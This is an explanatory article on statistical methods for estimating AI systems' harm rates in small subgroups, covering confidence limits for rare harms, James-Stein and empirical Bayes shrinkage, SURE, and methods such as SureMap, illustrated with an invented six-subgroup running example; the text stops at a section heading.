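# Estimating harm rates in small subgroups by combining a small audit with a large biased log

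## Why is a harm rate measured separately in each subgroup so unreliable?

A harm rate is the share of cases in which an AI system causes some defined harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm or a hospital's risk model passing over a patient who needed care. A system that harms 2% of its users overall (the pooled rate) may harm 15% of those who write in a particular language, and if those users are few, they will barely affect the pooled rate. So evaluators usually divide users or cases into subgroups, by language, age band, or an intersection of the two, and measure a separate rate for each.

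Harm rates can be estimated from an audit or from the deployment log. An audit applies a trusted procedure, such as review by a panel of doctors, to a small random sample of cases. The deployment log is a large record of real use, in which a harm appears if a user reported it or an automated system flagged it. Audit estimates are right on average, but the sample is small, so any one estimate can be far off. Estimates from the log vary little because the log is large, but they can be consistently wrong in the same direction, for instance because most harmed users never report the harm.

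Statisticians can combine the audit and the log by shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate part of the way toward a steadier value, called the target. The target might be the pooled rate or the log's figure. Willard James and Charles Stein showed around 1960 that shrinkage can lower the total error over several estimates at once, even when the original estimates are unbiased. The case for using it here starts with how unreliable the separate subgroup rates are.

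### Bias, variance and mean squared error

If we ran the same audit a thousand times, with a fresh random sample each time, the estimates of one subgroup's harm rate would vary. Their variance is their average squared distance from their own mean, and its square root is the standard error. Bias is the difference between that mean and the true rate. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true rate, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

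An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points has a mean squared error of 9 squared points. An estimate that is always exactly 2 points too low has a mean squared error of 4, so by this measure it is better despite its bias. Much of the argument over shrinkage is about when an evaluator should accept bias to get a lower mean squared error.

The usual practice is to split the audit by subgroup and compute each rate from that subgroup's cases alone. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) point out in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* that these estimates are unbiased, so all of their error comes from variance, which is typically inversely proportional to the number of cases. For a true rate p and n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 6%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points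 with 25 cases and 2.4 with 100, so it takes four times as many cases to halve the error.

Subgroups shrink quickly when they are defined by several attributes at once. Herlihy and colleagues used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Crossing sex, age and race or ethnicity gave 32 subgroups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. The researchers write that analysts tend to drop such subgroups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide the harms that a breakdown is meant to find.

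Publishing the rate anyway is no better. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, with separate rates for intersections of sex and race or ethnicity. In its worked example, one category has four men, three of whom scored above the median. The example reports their scoring rate as 75%, tied for the highest of any category, without a confidence interval. An exact 95% interval for three out of four runs from about 19% to 99%. Auditors may leave a category out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 people in the example, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

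### No harm in 20 cases

Harms are often rare, so a small sample may well contain none. Suppose an auditor judges 20 cases from one subgroup and finds no harm. The estimated rate is 0%, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, so the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this in a real test of language models on 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars in large samples.) They recommend using the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead. For no harm in 20 cases, both give an upper limit of about 16%.

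A one-sided version of the limit is easy to derive, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, do so for early medical trials. If the true rate is π, the chance that one case is free of harm is 1 − π, and the chance that n cases in a row are free of harm is (1 − π)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and solve for π:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A subgroup with no observed harm in 20 cases may still have a true rate of up to 13.9%. At any higher rate, 20 clean cases in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on this sort of evidence. The formula can also be used to plan how many cases to check. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes at least 29 cases, all of them clean, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

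Drug-safety staff use a rougher form of the limit, the rule of three, which puts it at 3/n (15% for 20 patients). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they apply it to age and sex subgroups too. It also reports that regulatory guidance tells them not to use rates from spontaneous reports to state how common a side effect is. An evaluator choosing between a small audit and a large file of user reports faces much the same problem.

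Comparisons between subgroups also have a minimum size, below which no disparity is large enough to detect, even if it is real. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how many unfavourable decisions a subgroup must have before a test at the 5% level can classify it as disadvantaged. If 30% of all people get an unfavourable decision, a subgroup of ten needs at least six. If 90% do, even a subgroup in which everyone is turned down needs at least 35 members.

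### What a guarantee for every subgroup costs

The obvious remedy is a bigger audit. How much bigger depends on how the auditor draws the cases.

In a proportional audit, the auditor samples at random from all use, so a subgroup that makes up a share m of use supplies about the same share of the sample. If the auditor needs n cases from that subgroup, the whole audit must contain about n/m cases. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example with an invented system and a failure limit of 5%. To have an 80% chance of confirming, at 97.5% confidence, that a subgroup with a true failure rate of 2% is within the limit, the auditor needs 312 cases from that subgroup. The whole audit must then contain 1,560 cases if the subgroup makes up 20% of use, 6,240 if it makes up 5%, and 31,200 if it makes up 1%. Promises about many subgroups require even more cases, because each promise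 is another chance to be wrong and the auditor must test each more strictly.

An audit of ordinary size can miss a badly harmed subgroup. In the same calculation, a subgroup making up 1% of use has a failure rate of 15%, three times the limit, while the rest of use has a failure rate of 2%. The overall rate is 2.1%, and the system passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. Only about four of those cases come from the subgroup. deVadoss concludes that such an audit provides no evidence about the subgroup, which is fair when the subgroup is 1% of use but too strong for large subgroups. If the failing subgroup makes up 20% of use, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, and the system passes the same audit only 4% of the time.

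The alternative is to fix each subgroup's sample size in advance. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) simulated both designs for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population. The subgroup's true harm rate was 4% and the limit was 10%, so a good audit should pass it. A random audit of 1,000 cases included about 20 from the subgroup and never passed it, because, by the arithmetic above, even 20 cases without harm cannot rule out rates up to 14%. A random audit of 2,500 cases included about 50 from the subgroup and passed it 9% of the time. When the auditor reserved 500 of the 1,000 places for the subgroup, the audit passed it every time.

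Mahato and Dhungana note that an auditor may have to screen roughly 25,000 records to find the 500 when the subgroup is 2% of the population. Fixing the sample size therefore saves work in judging cases but may not save work in finding them. If the log already records the attribute, as it often will for language, finding them takes almost no work. If somebody has to establish each user's age first, the factor of 1/m applies to the screening work instead.

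Fixed samples are common in tests built from scratch, where researchers don't have to search for members of each subgroup. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot configurations on simulated users in suicidal crisis. It kept exactly 10 conversations for each combination of chatbot, user persona and stage of crisis, 960 in all. An automated judge labelled the conversations, so this was not strictly an audit, but the arithmetic is the same. If none of the 10 conversations showed harm, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Combining the six personas gives 60 conversations per chatbot and stage. If none of those showed harm, the upper limit would fall to about 5%, but the combined result would not show which persona fares worst.

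Taking equal samples from each subgroup also makes the overall rate harder to estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this can oversample small subgroups and leave too few cases from the ones that hold most of a model's output. To get a rate for all use, an evaluator must also weight each subgroup by its real share. Neyman allocation, which is best in theory, takes more cases from subgroups where outcomes vary more, but nobody knows that variation before the audit. To get around this, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends letting auditors choose where to look next as results come in, because random evaluation rarely detects harms in small subgroups.

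### A running example

The data in the table below are invented, and later sections reuse them. An AI system serves six subgroups of equal size, A to F. Auditors have judged 100 random cases from each. The log holds 50,000 cases from each and records the harms that users reported or software flagged. The evaluator will act on any subgroup whose true harm rate is above 10%.

| Subgroup | Harms in 100 audited cases | Audited rate | Exact 95% interval | Rate recorded in the log |
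|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2% | 0.2–7.0% | 1.0% |
| B | 4 | 4% | 1.1–9.9% | 2.0% |
| C | 5 | 5% | 1.6–11.3% | 2.5% |
| D | 6 | 6% | 2.2–12.6% | 3.0% |
| E | 7 | 7% | 2.9–13.9% | 3.5% |
| F | 12 | 12% | 6.4–20.0% | 3.0% |
| All | 36 of 600 | 6% | | 2.5% |

An audit of 100 cases per subgroup is large by the standards of the diabetes data, but it still leaves most of the evaluator's question unanswered. Only A and B have intervals entirely below 10%. Only F has an audited rate above 10%, and its interval starts well below that threshold.

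Official statisticians would withhold most of this table. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide from the US public-health agency, sets out a standard under which they suppress a percentage if it is based on fewer than 30 people, or if its 95% interval is between 5 and 30 points wide and that width exceeds 130% of the percentage itself. A to E all fail the second test. F passes, at 114%, mostly because its rate is high. The rule may be sensible for a statistical yearbook, but the evaluator still has to decide what to do about C, D and E.

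F is the hardest subgroup to interpret. Its audited rate is well above the others, but its logged rate is only 3.0%, the same as D's and lower than E's. Sampling noise in the log cannot explain this, since the standard error of a 3% rate over 50,000 cases is less than a tenth of a percentage point. F's high audited rate may be due to chance. If all six subgroups had a true rate of 6%, at least one would still show 12 or more harms in 100 audited cases about one time in ten. Or F's users may really be harmed more often, with their harms going unrecorded for some reason. A large enough audit could distinguish these explanations without the log, but if F's true rate is 12%, an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 10% would take roughly 1,500 judged cases from F alone.

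## Why does moving every subgroup toward the average reduce total error?

Suppose the evaluator had only one subgroup, F, and a guess at its harm rate made before the audit. Moving the audited rate toward the guess adds bias, but it also lowers the variance, because the guess stays the same from one audit to the next. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works out the best compromise. If s² is the sampling variance of the audited rate and d is the distance between the guess and the true rate, the best fraction of the way to move is

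s² / (s² + d²)

and the mean squared error falls by the same fraction. If the guess is wrong by one standard error, moving the audited rate halfway toward it halves the mean squared error. If the guess is wrong by ten standard errors, the best move is about 1% of the way, which gains almost nothing.

Nobody knows d, which is why Rasmusen calls the estimator that uses it the oracle estimator. With several subgroups, though, the audited rates give some information about how far the true rates typically lie from a target, and an evaluator can use that information to decide how far to move all the audited rates.

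### Stein's paradox

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered several unknown quantities, each measured with independent, normally distributed error of the same known variance. The usual estimator takes each measurement as the estimate of its quantity. One estimator dominates another if its expected total squared error is no higher for any true values and lower for some. Stein proved that some estimator dominates the usual one when there are three or more quantities, but none does when there are only one or two.

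The result became known as Stein's paradox because the quantities can be unrelated. They could be a chatbot's harm rate, the weight of a parcel and the length of a bridge, in units that give all three measurements the same error variance. Moving all three measurements toward an arbitrary point by the right amount still lowers the expected total error.

Stein gave a rough geometric reason. Noise adds s², on average, to the squared distance between each measurement and a chosen target. Summed over K quantities, the squared distances are therefore larger on average by Ks² for the measurements than for the true values. When K is large, the sum is almost certainly larger in any one sample too, so an analyst who reports the raw measurements is almost certainly reporting values that are too spread out.

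The 1956 proof showed that a better estimator exists, but Stein described the results as unready for immediate practical use. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit one:

estimate = target + (1 − (K − 2)s²/S₀) × (measurement − target)

S₀ is the sum of squared distances between the measurements and their targets. If every true value equals its target, the expected total error is 2s² however many quantities there are, compared with Ks² for the raw measurements. For six quantities, this cuts the expected error by two thirds. As the true values move away from the targets, the expected error rises gradually toward Ks² without reaching it. A bad target does little damage because it makes S₀ large, which brings the factor in brackets close to 1 and keeps the estimates close to the raw measurements.

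### Using the average as the target

An evaluator may have no target in mind before the audit. The natural choice is then the average of the audited rates, an idea that Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, credit to the statistician Lindley. The formula barely changes:

estimate = average + (1 − (K − 3)s²/S) × (audited rate − average)

S is now the sum of squared deviations of the audited rates from their average. The 2 becomes a 3 because the average is computed from the data. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so K subgroups have only K − 1 independent deviations. Stein's result requires at least three independent deviations, so this version requires at least four subgroups. With three subgroups, K − 3 is zero and the audited rates are left unchanged.

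In the running example, the six audited rates average 6%. A 6% rate in 100 cases has a sampling variance of 0.06 × 0.94/100, so s² = 0.000564, or 5.64 squared percentage points. The deviations from the average are −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 6 points, so S = 58 squared points, or 0.0058. The factor is

1 − 3 × 0.000564/0.0058 = 0.71

Each subgroup keeps 71% of its distance from the average. F moves from 12% to about 10.2%, and A from 2% to about 3.2%. D is already at the average and stays there.

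The factor can turn negative if the audited rates are unusually close together. If S were 10 squared points, the factor would be −0.69, and a subgroup with an above-average audited rate would get a below-average estimate, which makes no sense. The positive-part rule replaces a negative factor with zero, so every subgroup's estimate is the average. Efron and Morris note that this change further lowers the expected total error when the target is fixed, whatever the true values are.

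### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee applies to the total squared error over all subgroups, averaged over repeated audits, but not to each subgroup separately. Stein warned in the original paper that a gain in the total must come with a loss for certain components. Stein also noted that little or no improvement may be possible if the goal is to reduce the largest single error instead of the sum of squares.

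The theorem also assumes normal errors with a known, equal variance. James and Stein gave a version for an unknown variance that requires a separate estimate of it. They also stated, without printing the proof, that a small enough adjustment still reduces total error when the errors aren't normal. But that extension assumes that the spread of the errors doesn't depend on the true value, and for audited harm rates it does. With 100 audited cases, the standard error is 1.4 points for a true rate of 2% and 3.2 points for a true rate of 12%.

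The strict guarantee fails for counts. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982) applies here because an audit of 100 cases in each of six subgroups has only finitely many possible results. Alam's *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities* (1979) gives the related result that, when each case falls into one of several categories, no estimator dominates the observed shares as estimates of the category probabilities.

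Moving every subgroup toward the average can increase total error in extreme cases. Suppose five subgroups have a true harm rate of exactly 0% and the sixth has a rate of exactly 100%. Every audit then gives the correct rate for every subgroup, so any shrinkage adds error. No real system looks like this, so the exception matters less in practice than in theory. Still, the normal approximation is poor for a subgroup like A, where the auditors found two harms. For harm rates, the theorem is a good reason to expect a lower total error, but it doesn't prove it.

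### The same formula from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model also leads to this kind of estimate. It assumes that the subgroups' true rates come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance t², and that each audited rate equals the true rate plus noise with variance s². This treats the subgroups as exchangeable, meaning that there is no prior reason to expect a higher harm rate in one than in another.

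The evaluator then has two pieces of evidence about F. One is F's audited rate, which misses the truth with variance s². The other is the mean m, which misses it with variance t², because that is how much the true rates differ from the mean. The best combination weights each piece by the inverse of its variance, so the audited rate gets a weight of

(1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/t²) = t² / (t² + s²)

and m gets the rest. If the subgroups hardly differ, t² is small and F should move most of the way to the mean. If they differ a great deal, F should stay close to its own audited rate. The fraction moved, s²/(s² + t²), has the same form as Rasmusen's oracle fraction, with the variance between subgroups in place of the unknown squared distance.

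In empirical Bayes, the evaluator estimates m and t² from the audited rates, using their average as m. The audited rates vary because of both noise and real differences, so S is on average (K − 1)(s² + t²). In the running example, noise alone would produce an S of about 5 × 5.64 = 28 squared points, but the observed S is 58, so roughly half of the variation in the audited rates is noise. Dividing S by 5 and subtracting s² gives t² = 5.96 squared points, so the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

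Putting that into the formula gives a weight of 5.96/(5.96 + 5.64) = 0.51, which moves F to 9.1%. With the same data and model, the James-Stein formula gave a weight of 0.71 and moved F to 10.2%. The results differ because this method moves each rate a fraction (K − 1)s²/S of the way to the average, while James-Stein moves it (K − 3)s²/S of the way.

Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, explains the discrepancy. The estimate of t² is right on average, as long as the evaluator allows it to go negative. But the fraction s²/(s² + t²) rises more and more steeply as t² shrinks, so the evaluator overestimates the fraction by a lot when the audited rates happen to lie close together and underestimates it by only a little when they happen to lie far apart. The plug-in fraction is therefore too large on average. Multiplying it by (K − 3)/(K − 1) removes the bias, which turns K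 − 1 into K − 3.

The correction is large when there are few subgroups. With six subgroups, the plug-in fraction is 67% larger than the corrected one. With 20 it is 12% larger, and with 100 it is 2% larger.

### Estimating the error without knowing the truth

Stein later found a way to estimate the mean squared error of a shrunken estimate from the data alone. Statisticians call it Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), where "risk" means expected error. For a fixed target, it takes only a few lines of algebra.

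Suppose the evaluator moves an audited rate x a fixed fraction b of the way toward a target. The variance of the result is (1 − b)²s² and its squared bias is b²d², where d is again the unknown distance between the true rate and the target. The squared distance between x and the target is observable, and on average it equals d² + s². So the evaluator can replace d² with that squared distance minus s². The estimated error is then

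b² × (x − target)² + (1 − 2b)s²

which contains nothing unknown. The evaluator adds this up over all subgroups and picks the b with the lowest total.

*SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model* (Xie, Kou and Brown, 2012) gives the error estimate for moving rates toward their average, which includes a small adjustment because each audited rate helps determine that average. In the running example, moving every audited rate a fraction b of the way to the average gives an estimated total error, in squared points, of 33.8 − 56.4b + 58b². Leaving the audited rates alone (b = 0) gives 33.8, and giving every subgroup the pooled rate (b = 1) gives 35.4, so complete pooling looks slightly worse than no pooling. The minimum is 20.1, at b = 0.49.

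That b is again the plug-in fraction, (K − 1)s²/S. The estimate of 20.1 is too low because it treats b as fixed in advance, when the evaluator chose it using the same six rates. Stein's method can correct for this by treating b as a function of the data. The estimated total error is then 31.1 for the K − 1 version and 28.9 for the K − 3 version, compared with 33.8 for the raw rates. The K − 3 version is the James-Stein formula, so that formula reduces the estimated error by about 15%, though this figure is rough because it is based on only six subgroups.

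Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of subgroups grows, choosing the amount of shrinkage by SURE does as well as choosing it with knowledge of the true rates. The proof doesn't require the true rates to follow any particular distribution.

### Working with counts

An audit produces counts of harms, so it is more natural to model the counts directly. The beta-binomial model assumes that each subgroup's harms follow a binomial distribution and that the true rates follow a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1. The beta distribution has a convenient interpretation. It acts like a set of γ earlier cases, judged before the audit began, with a harm rate of m. The estimate simply adds them to the audited cases:

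estimate = (harms found + γm) / (n + γ)

The audited rate therefore gets a weight of n/(n + γ). Xie, Kou and Brown (2016), in *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions*, derive an unbiased risk estimate for this model too. In the running example, this estimate is lowest when γ is about 93. Using that value is equivalent to adding 93 imaginary cases, containing 5.6 harms, to each subgroup's audit. F then has 17.6 harms in 193 cases, or 9.1%.

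| Subgroup | Audited rate | James-Stein, K − 3 | Beta-binomial, γ = 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| B | 4% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| C | 5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| D | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| E | 7% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| F | 12% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

Modelling the counts makes little difference here, since the normal plug-in estimate for F was also 9.1%. Nearly all of the gap between the table's last two columns comes from using K − 3 in one and K − 1 in the other, because the risk estimate for counts also treats the amount of shrinkage as fixed in advance.

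Other reasonable methods give different estimates for F. In their simulations, Xie and colleagues also used a textbook method that estimates the spread of the true rates from S/K instead of S/(K − 1). In the running example, it gives γ = 139 and an estimate of 8.5% for F. Efron and Morris kept the James-Stein formula but first applied an arcsine transformation to the observed rates, which makes the sampling variance nearly the same at every rate. That would give an estimate of 9.9% for F.

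Four defensible methods put F's harm rate at 8.5%, 9.1%, 9.9% and 10.2%, and the evaluator's threshold is 10%. With only six subgroups, the data don't determine the amount of shrinkage well enough to tell whether F's estimate should be above or below that threshold. If the evaluator decides by the shrunken rate alone, the decision depends partly on the choice of formula.

### Unequal sample sizes

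The subgroups in the running example all have 100 audited cases, but equal numbers are rare in practice. Morris says that variances differ in almost all applications, and that analysts should not use Stein's estimator when they do.

The Bayesian formula extends easily to subgroups with different sampling variances. Each subgroup's audited rate has a weight of t²/(t² + sᵢ²), or nᵢ/(nᵢ + γ) for counts, so small subgroups move further toward the average. For example, suppose three subgroups each have an audited rate of 12%, the average is 6% and γ = 93. The estimate is 7.3% for the subgroup with 25 cases, 9.1% for the one with 100 and 10.9% for the one with 400.

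Shrinkage can change the ranking of subgroups, but only when their variances differ. Efron and Morris used data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the level expected for its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 points. After shrinkage, it was 3.5% above and ranked twelfth. The next city was 21% above the expected level, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, it was 19% above and ranked first.

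James and Stein's proof does not cover sensible weights, which shrink noisy groups more than precisely measured ones. Xie and colleagues point out that the typical estimators that keep a guarantee for every set of true values do the reverse, which few evaluators would accept. The alternative is to give up the guarantee for any fixed number of subgroups and rely on the large-sample result for SURE, which covers unequal variances.

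Another advantage of SURE is that it doesn't assume a subgroup's harm rate is unrelated to its sample size, as standard empirical Bayes methods implicitly do. The two may well be related in an audit, for instance if a chatbot works worst in the languages that the fewest people use. Xie and colleagues tested a version of SURE in simulations with 20 to 500 groups. In one simulation, where the noisier groups had systematically higher true values, it had clearly lower error than an extended James-Stein estimator.

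They also recommend using the plain average of the group rates as the target instead of an average weighted by sample size, because the weighted average may be biased when a group's size is related to its rate. The pooled rate in a proportional audit is weighted this way, so using it as the target would pull the small subgroups toward the majority's rate.

### The baseball demonstration

The best-known demonstration of shrinkage uses baseball. At a meeting in 1972, the statistician John Tukey said that Stein's method would reduce error by no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris responded with examples, including the baseball one, in which they could check the estimates against later results.

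Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. Because every player had the same number of at-bats, applying the arcsine transformation to their early averages gave roughly equal variances. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to the method.

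The formula moved each player's early average 79% of the way toward the group average. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, and the shrunken ones from .239 to .290. On the transformed scale, shrinking reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5. The shrunken estimate was closer than the early average to the later average for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Clemente, who hit .400 early and .346 for the rest of the season, while the formula gave .290.

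Harm audits won't always gain this much. Under the Bayesian model, Morris shows that moving estimates toward the average has an expected reduction in total error of (K − 3)/K times the fraction of the distance they should move. This is 66% for the baseball data, or a ratio of about 2.9, so Efron and Morris were slightly lucky to get 3.5. For the running example it is 15%, the same as the estimate from Stein's method. The baseball reduction is larger because the players differed little in ability compared with the noise in 45 at-bats, and there were 18 of them. The six subgroups seem to differ by about as much as the noise in 100 cases, and with only six the evaluator gets just half of the ideal reduction.

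## Has pooling made subgroup evaluations of AI systems more accurate?

Researchers who test pooling on AI systems usually check their estimates against a large labelled dataset, much as Efron and Morris checked their baseball estimates against the rest of the season. They compute each subgroup's rate from all the data and treat it as the truth. Then they draw a small, audit-sized random sample, estimate the rates from it with each method, and measure the error. They repeat the draw many times and average each method's error.

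In the main tests published since 2024, pooled estimates had a lower average error than separate subgroup rates on nearly every dataset. The gain varied a lot, and much of the variation came from the choice of target.

### Three methods on the diabetes data

Herlihy and colleagues ran one of these tests on their diabetes records. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and assumed the hospital would refer the 20% with the highest scores to a follow-up programme. For each of the 32 subgroups, they estimated six measures, including the false negative rate (the share of returning patients whom the system failed to refer). They calculated the true values from 73,988 admissions and the estimates from samples of 5,000.

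They compared the separate rates with James-Stein, empirical Bayes and a method of their own, structured regression. It predicts a subgroup's rate by adding up an overall constant, a coefficient for each attribute (race, age band and sex), and a coefficient for that particular subgroup. It can also use other features, such as the subgroup's average number of earlier hospital visits. The coefficients are the ones that minimise

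sum of (predicted rate − sample rate)² / variance + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The first term keeps the predictions close to the sample rates, especially in large subgroups, where the variance is small. The second term penalises large coefficients. If λ is zero, every prediction equals the sample rate, because each subgroup has its own coefficient. If λ is very large, the coefficients shrink to zero and every subgroup gets the same weighted average. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the sample and checking it against the other tenth, ten times.

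All three shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the separate rates, especially in subgroups of 25 patients or fewer. The three nearly tied, so on these data an evaluator could have gotten most of the gain from a one-line formula. Structured regression tended to do best in the small subgroups, while empirical Bayes was marginally better in the large ones. An older and more elaborate Bayesian method, which models the system's risk scores, did worse than all three.

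### A target built from attributes

Shrinking subgroup estimates toward the pooled rate ignores the traits that some subgroups share. If a system works badly for patients over 80 in general, that is evidence that it works badly for Hispanic women over 80, even if the sample contains only six of them. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to use this kind of evidence.

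SureMap first treats each subgroup's audited rate as a normal measurement of the true rate, with variance σ²/n for n cases. It uses one value of σ² for all subgroups, which it estimates from the whole sample. It then assumes that the true rates have an additive structure. For subgroups that combine sex and age, the assumption is

true rate = overall effect + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of this combination

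Each effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The overall, sex, age and combination effects each have their own variance, so this version has four variances to set, and a version with three attributes has eight. Setting a large variance for age means assuming big differences between age bands. Extreme settings reproduce the simpler estimators. A very large combination variance gives the audited rates, and a very large overall variance with the others set to zero gives every subgroup the pooled rate.

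SureMap picks the variances that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, so it doesn't hold back any of the scarce data for tuning. It then combines the additive structure with the audited rates, weighting each according to its variance, as in the Bayesian formula for a single target.

In the running example, suppose A, B and C are three age bands of English speakers, and D, E and F are three age bands of Spanish speakers.

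| Subgroup | Language | Age | Audited rate | Shrunk toward pooled rate | SureMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | under 30 | 2% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| B | English | 30–60 | 4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| C | English | over 60 | 5% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| D | Spanish | under 30 | 6% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| E | Spanish | 30–60 | 7% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| F | Spanish | over 60 | 12% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

SureMap keeps 97% of the overall average, 83% of the difference between the languages and 47% of the differences between the age bands. Beyond the effects of language and age, the subgroups differ by less than noise alone would typically produce, so SureMap sets the combination effects to zero. D's audited rate is exactly average, but its estimate rises to 6.8% because the other Spanish-speaking subgroups have high rates.

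The approach has limits, as the estimate for subgroup F shows. Adding the unshrunk effects of language and age to the overall average predicts a rate of 10.8% for F, above the evaluator's 10% threshold. SureMap shrinks those effects too, so its estimate is 8.9%, below the threshold.

### What SureMap gained

Khodak and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with a single evaluator. The first was the diabetes data. In the second, a language model (Llama 3 70B) guessed from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The third consisted of transcripts by the speech recogniser Whisper, scored by the share of words it got wrong. The researchers drew 200 samples at each of many sample sizes.

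On the diabetes and income data, SureMap was clearly more accurate than the separate rates, the pooled rate, a James-Stein estimator and structured regression. Its largest gains were in subgroups with little data. On the speech data, it roughly matched the James-Stein estimator. When the speech samples were extremely small, giving every subgroup the pooled rate was most accurate, but this was no longer competitive with even modestly more data.

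The larger gains came from using other organisations' audits. Many organisations may buy the same AI system and evaluate it on their own users. SureMap can use the other clients' results to set a separate target for each subgroup, and it needs only their subgroup rates and sample sizes, not their records. Khodak and colleagues also gave these targets an additive structure and shrank them in the same way, because choosing targets by directly minimising the estimated error fails when there are few clients. With only one client, that method sets the targets to the client's own audited rates, so the estimates don't change.

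This version was tested on an income model trained in California, with 50 other places (the other states plus territories) as the clients. With samples a tenth the size of the full data, adding the other clients' results roughly halved the average absolute error in a typical state, compared with estimating each client's rates separately. The error rose in two states. A James-Stein estimator that used the other states' average as its target usually reduced the error by less, but it did so in all 50, so an evaluator who most wants to avoid making any one client's estimates worse might prefer it.

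The ranking reversed on speech data that the researchers had split into 20 artificial clients. SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client, while the James-Stein version did substantially worse for clients whose true rates were far from the centre. SureMap beat every single-client method even with results from only one other client.

Khodak and colleagues also removed parts of the additive structure to see which ones mattered. On the income data, including an overall effect helped when samples were small, and adding the effects of single attributes helped substantially more. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the single-client version slightly worse and didn't change the multi-client version. So in this dataset at least, the method could learn most of what other subgroups reveal about older women from how the system did for older people and for women.

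### A target predicted by a model

An evaluator can also predict each subgroup's rate with a regression model and use the prediction as the target. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* for the accuracy of four language models on question-answering benchmarks. Each subgroup was one model's answers on one topic. The regression's inputs were the question text, the language models' confidence scores, and the model and task each answer came from.

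Their estimator moves each sample rate a fraction s²/(s² + A) of the way toward the prediction, where A is the average squared distance between the predictions and the true rates. This is the empirical Bayes formula again, with A in place of the variance between subgroups, so a regression that predicts badly gets little weight. A regression can look more accurate than it is on the data used to fit it, so the researchers fitted it on half of the data and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

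Across 1,000 samples from each multiple-choice dataset, the mean squared error of the combined estimates averaged about 30% below that of the separate rates and 20% below that of the regression's predictions alone. The figures below show why combining the two works. They give the mean squared error at fixed sample sizes for a typical dataset, as a percentage of the error of the separate rates.

| Cases per subgroup | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
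|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 103% | 84% |
| 50 | 152% | 86% |

The regression's bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so by 50 cases the regression is much worse than no pooling. Empirical Bayes gives the regression less weight as the sample rates become more precise.

Empirical Bayes was still less accurate than other methods in some tests. On text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, its mean squared error was 60% higher than that of the separate rates, although both errors were small. Two of the eight prediction tasks on tabular data, about criminal reoffending and students' maths results, had fewer than ten subgroups. On those two, the regression alone was more accurate than empirical Bayes, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that so few subgroups may not be enough to fit the regression and estimate A well. The running example has six subgroups, so this is a concern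 for audits like it. On the multiple-choice data, empirical Bayes and structured regression had similar accuracy overall, and the researchers advise using whichever is easier to implement.

When the researchers removed the regression's inputs one group at a time, the error rose most without the language models' identities and the confidence scores. The text of the questions hardly helped. In effect, the regression estimated one rate per language model and applied it to every topic, so its target was close to a separate pooled rate for each model.

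### How much comes from pooling itself?

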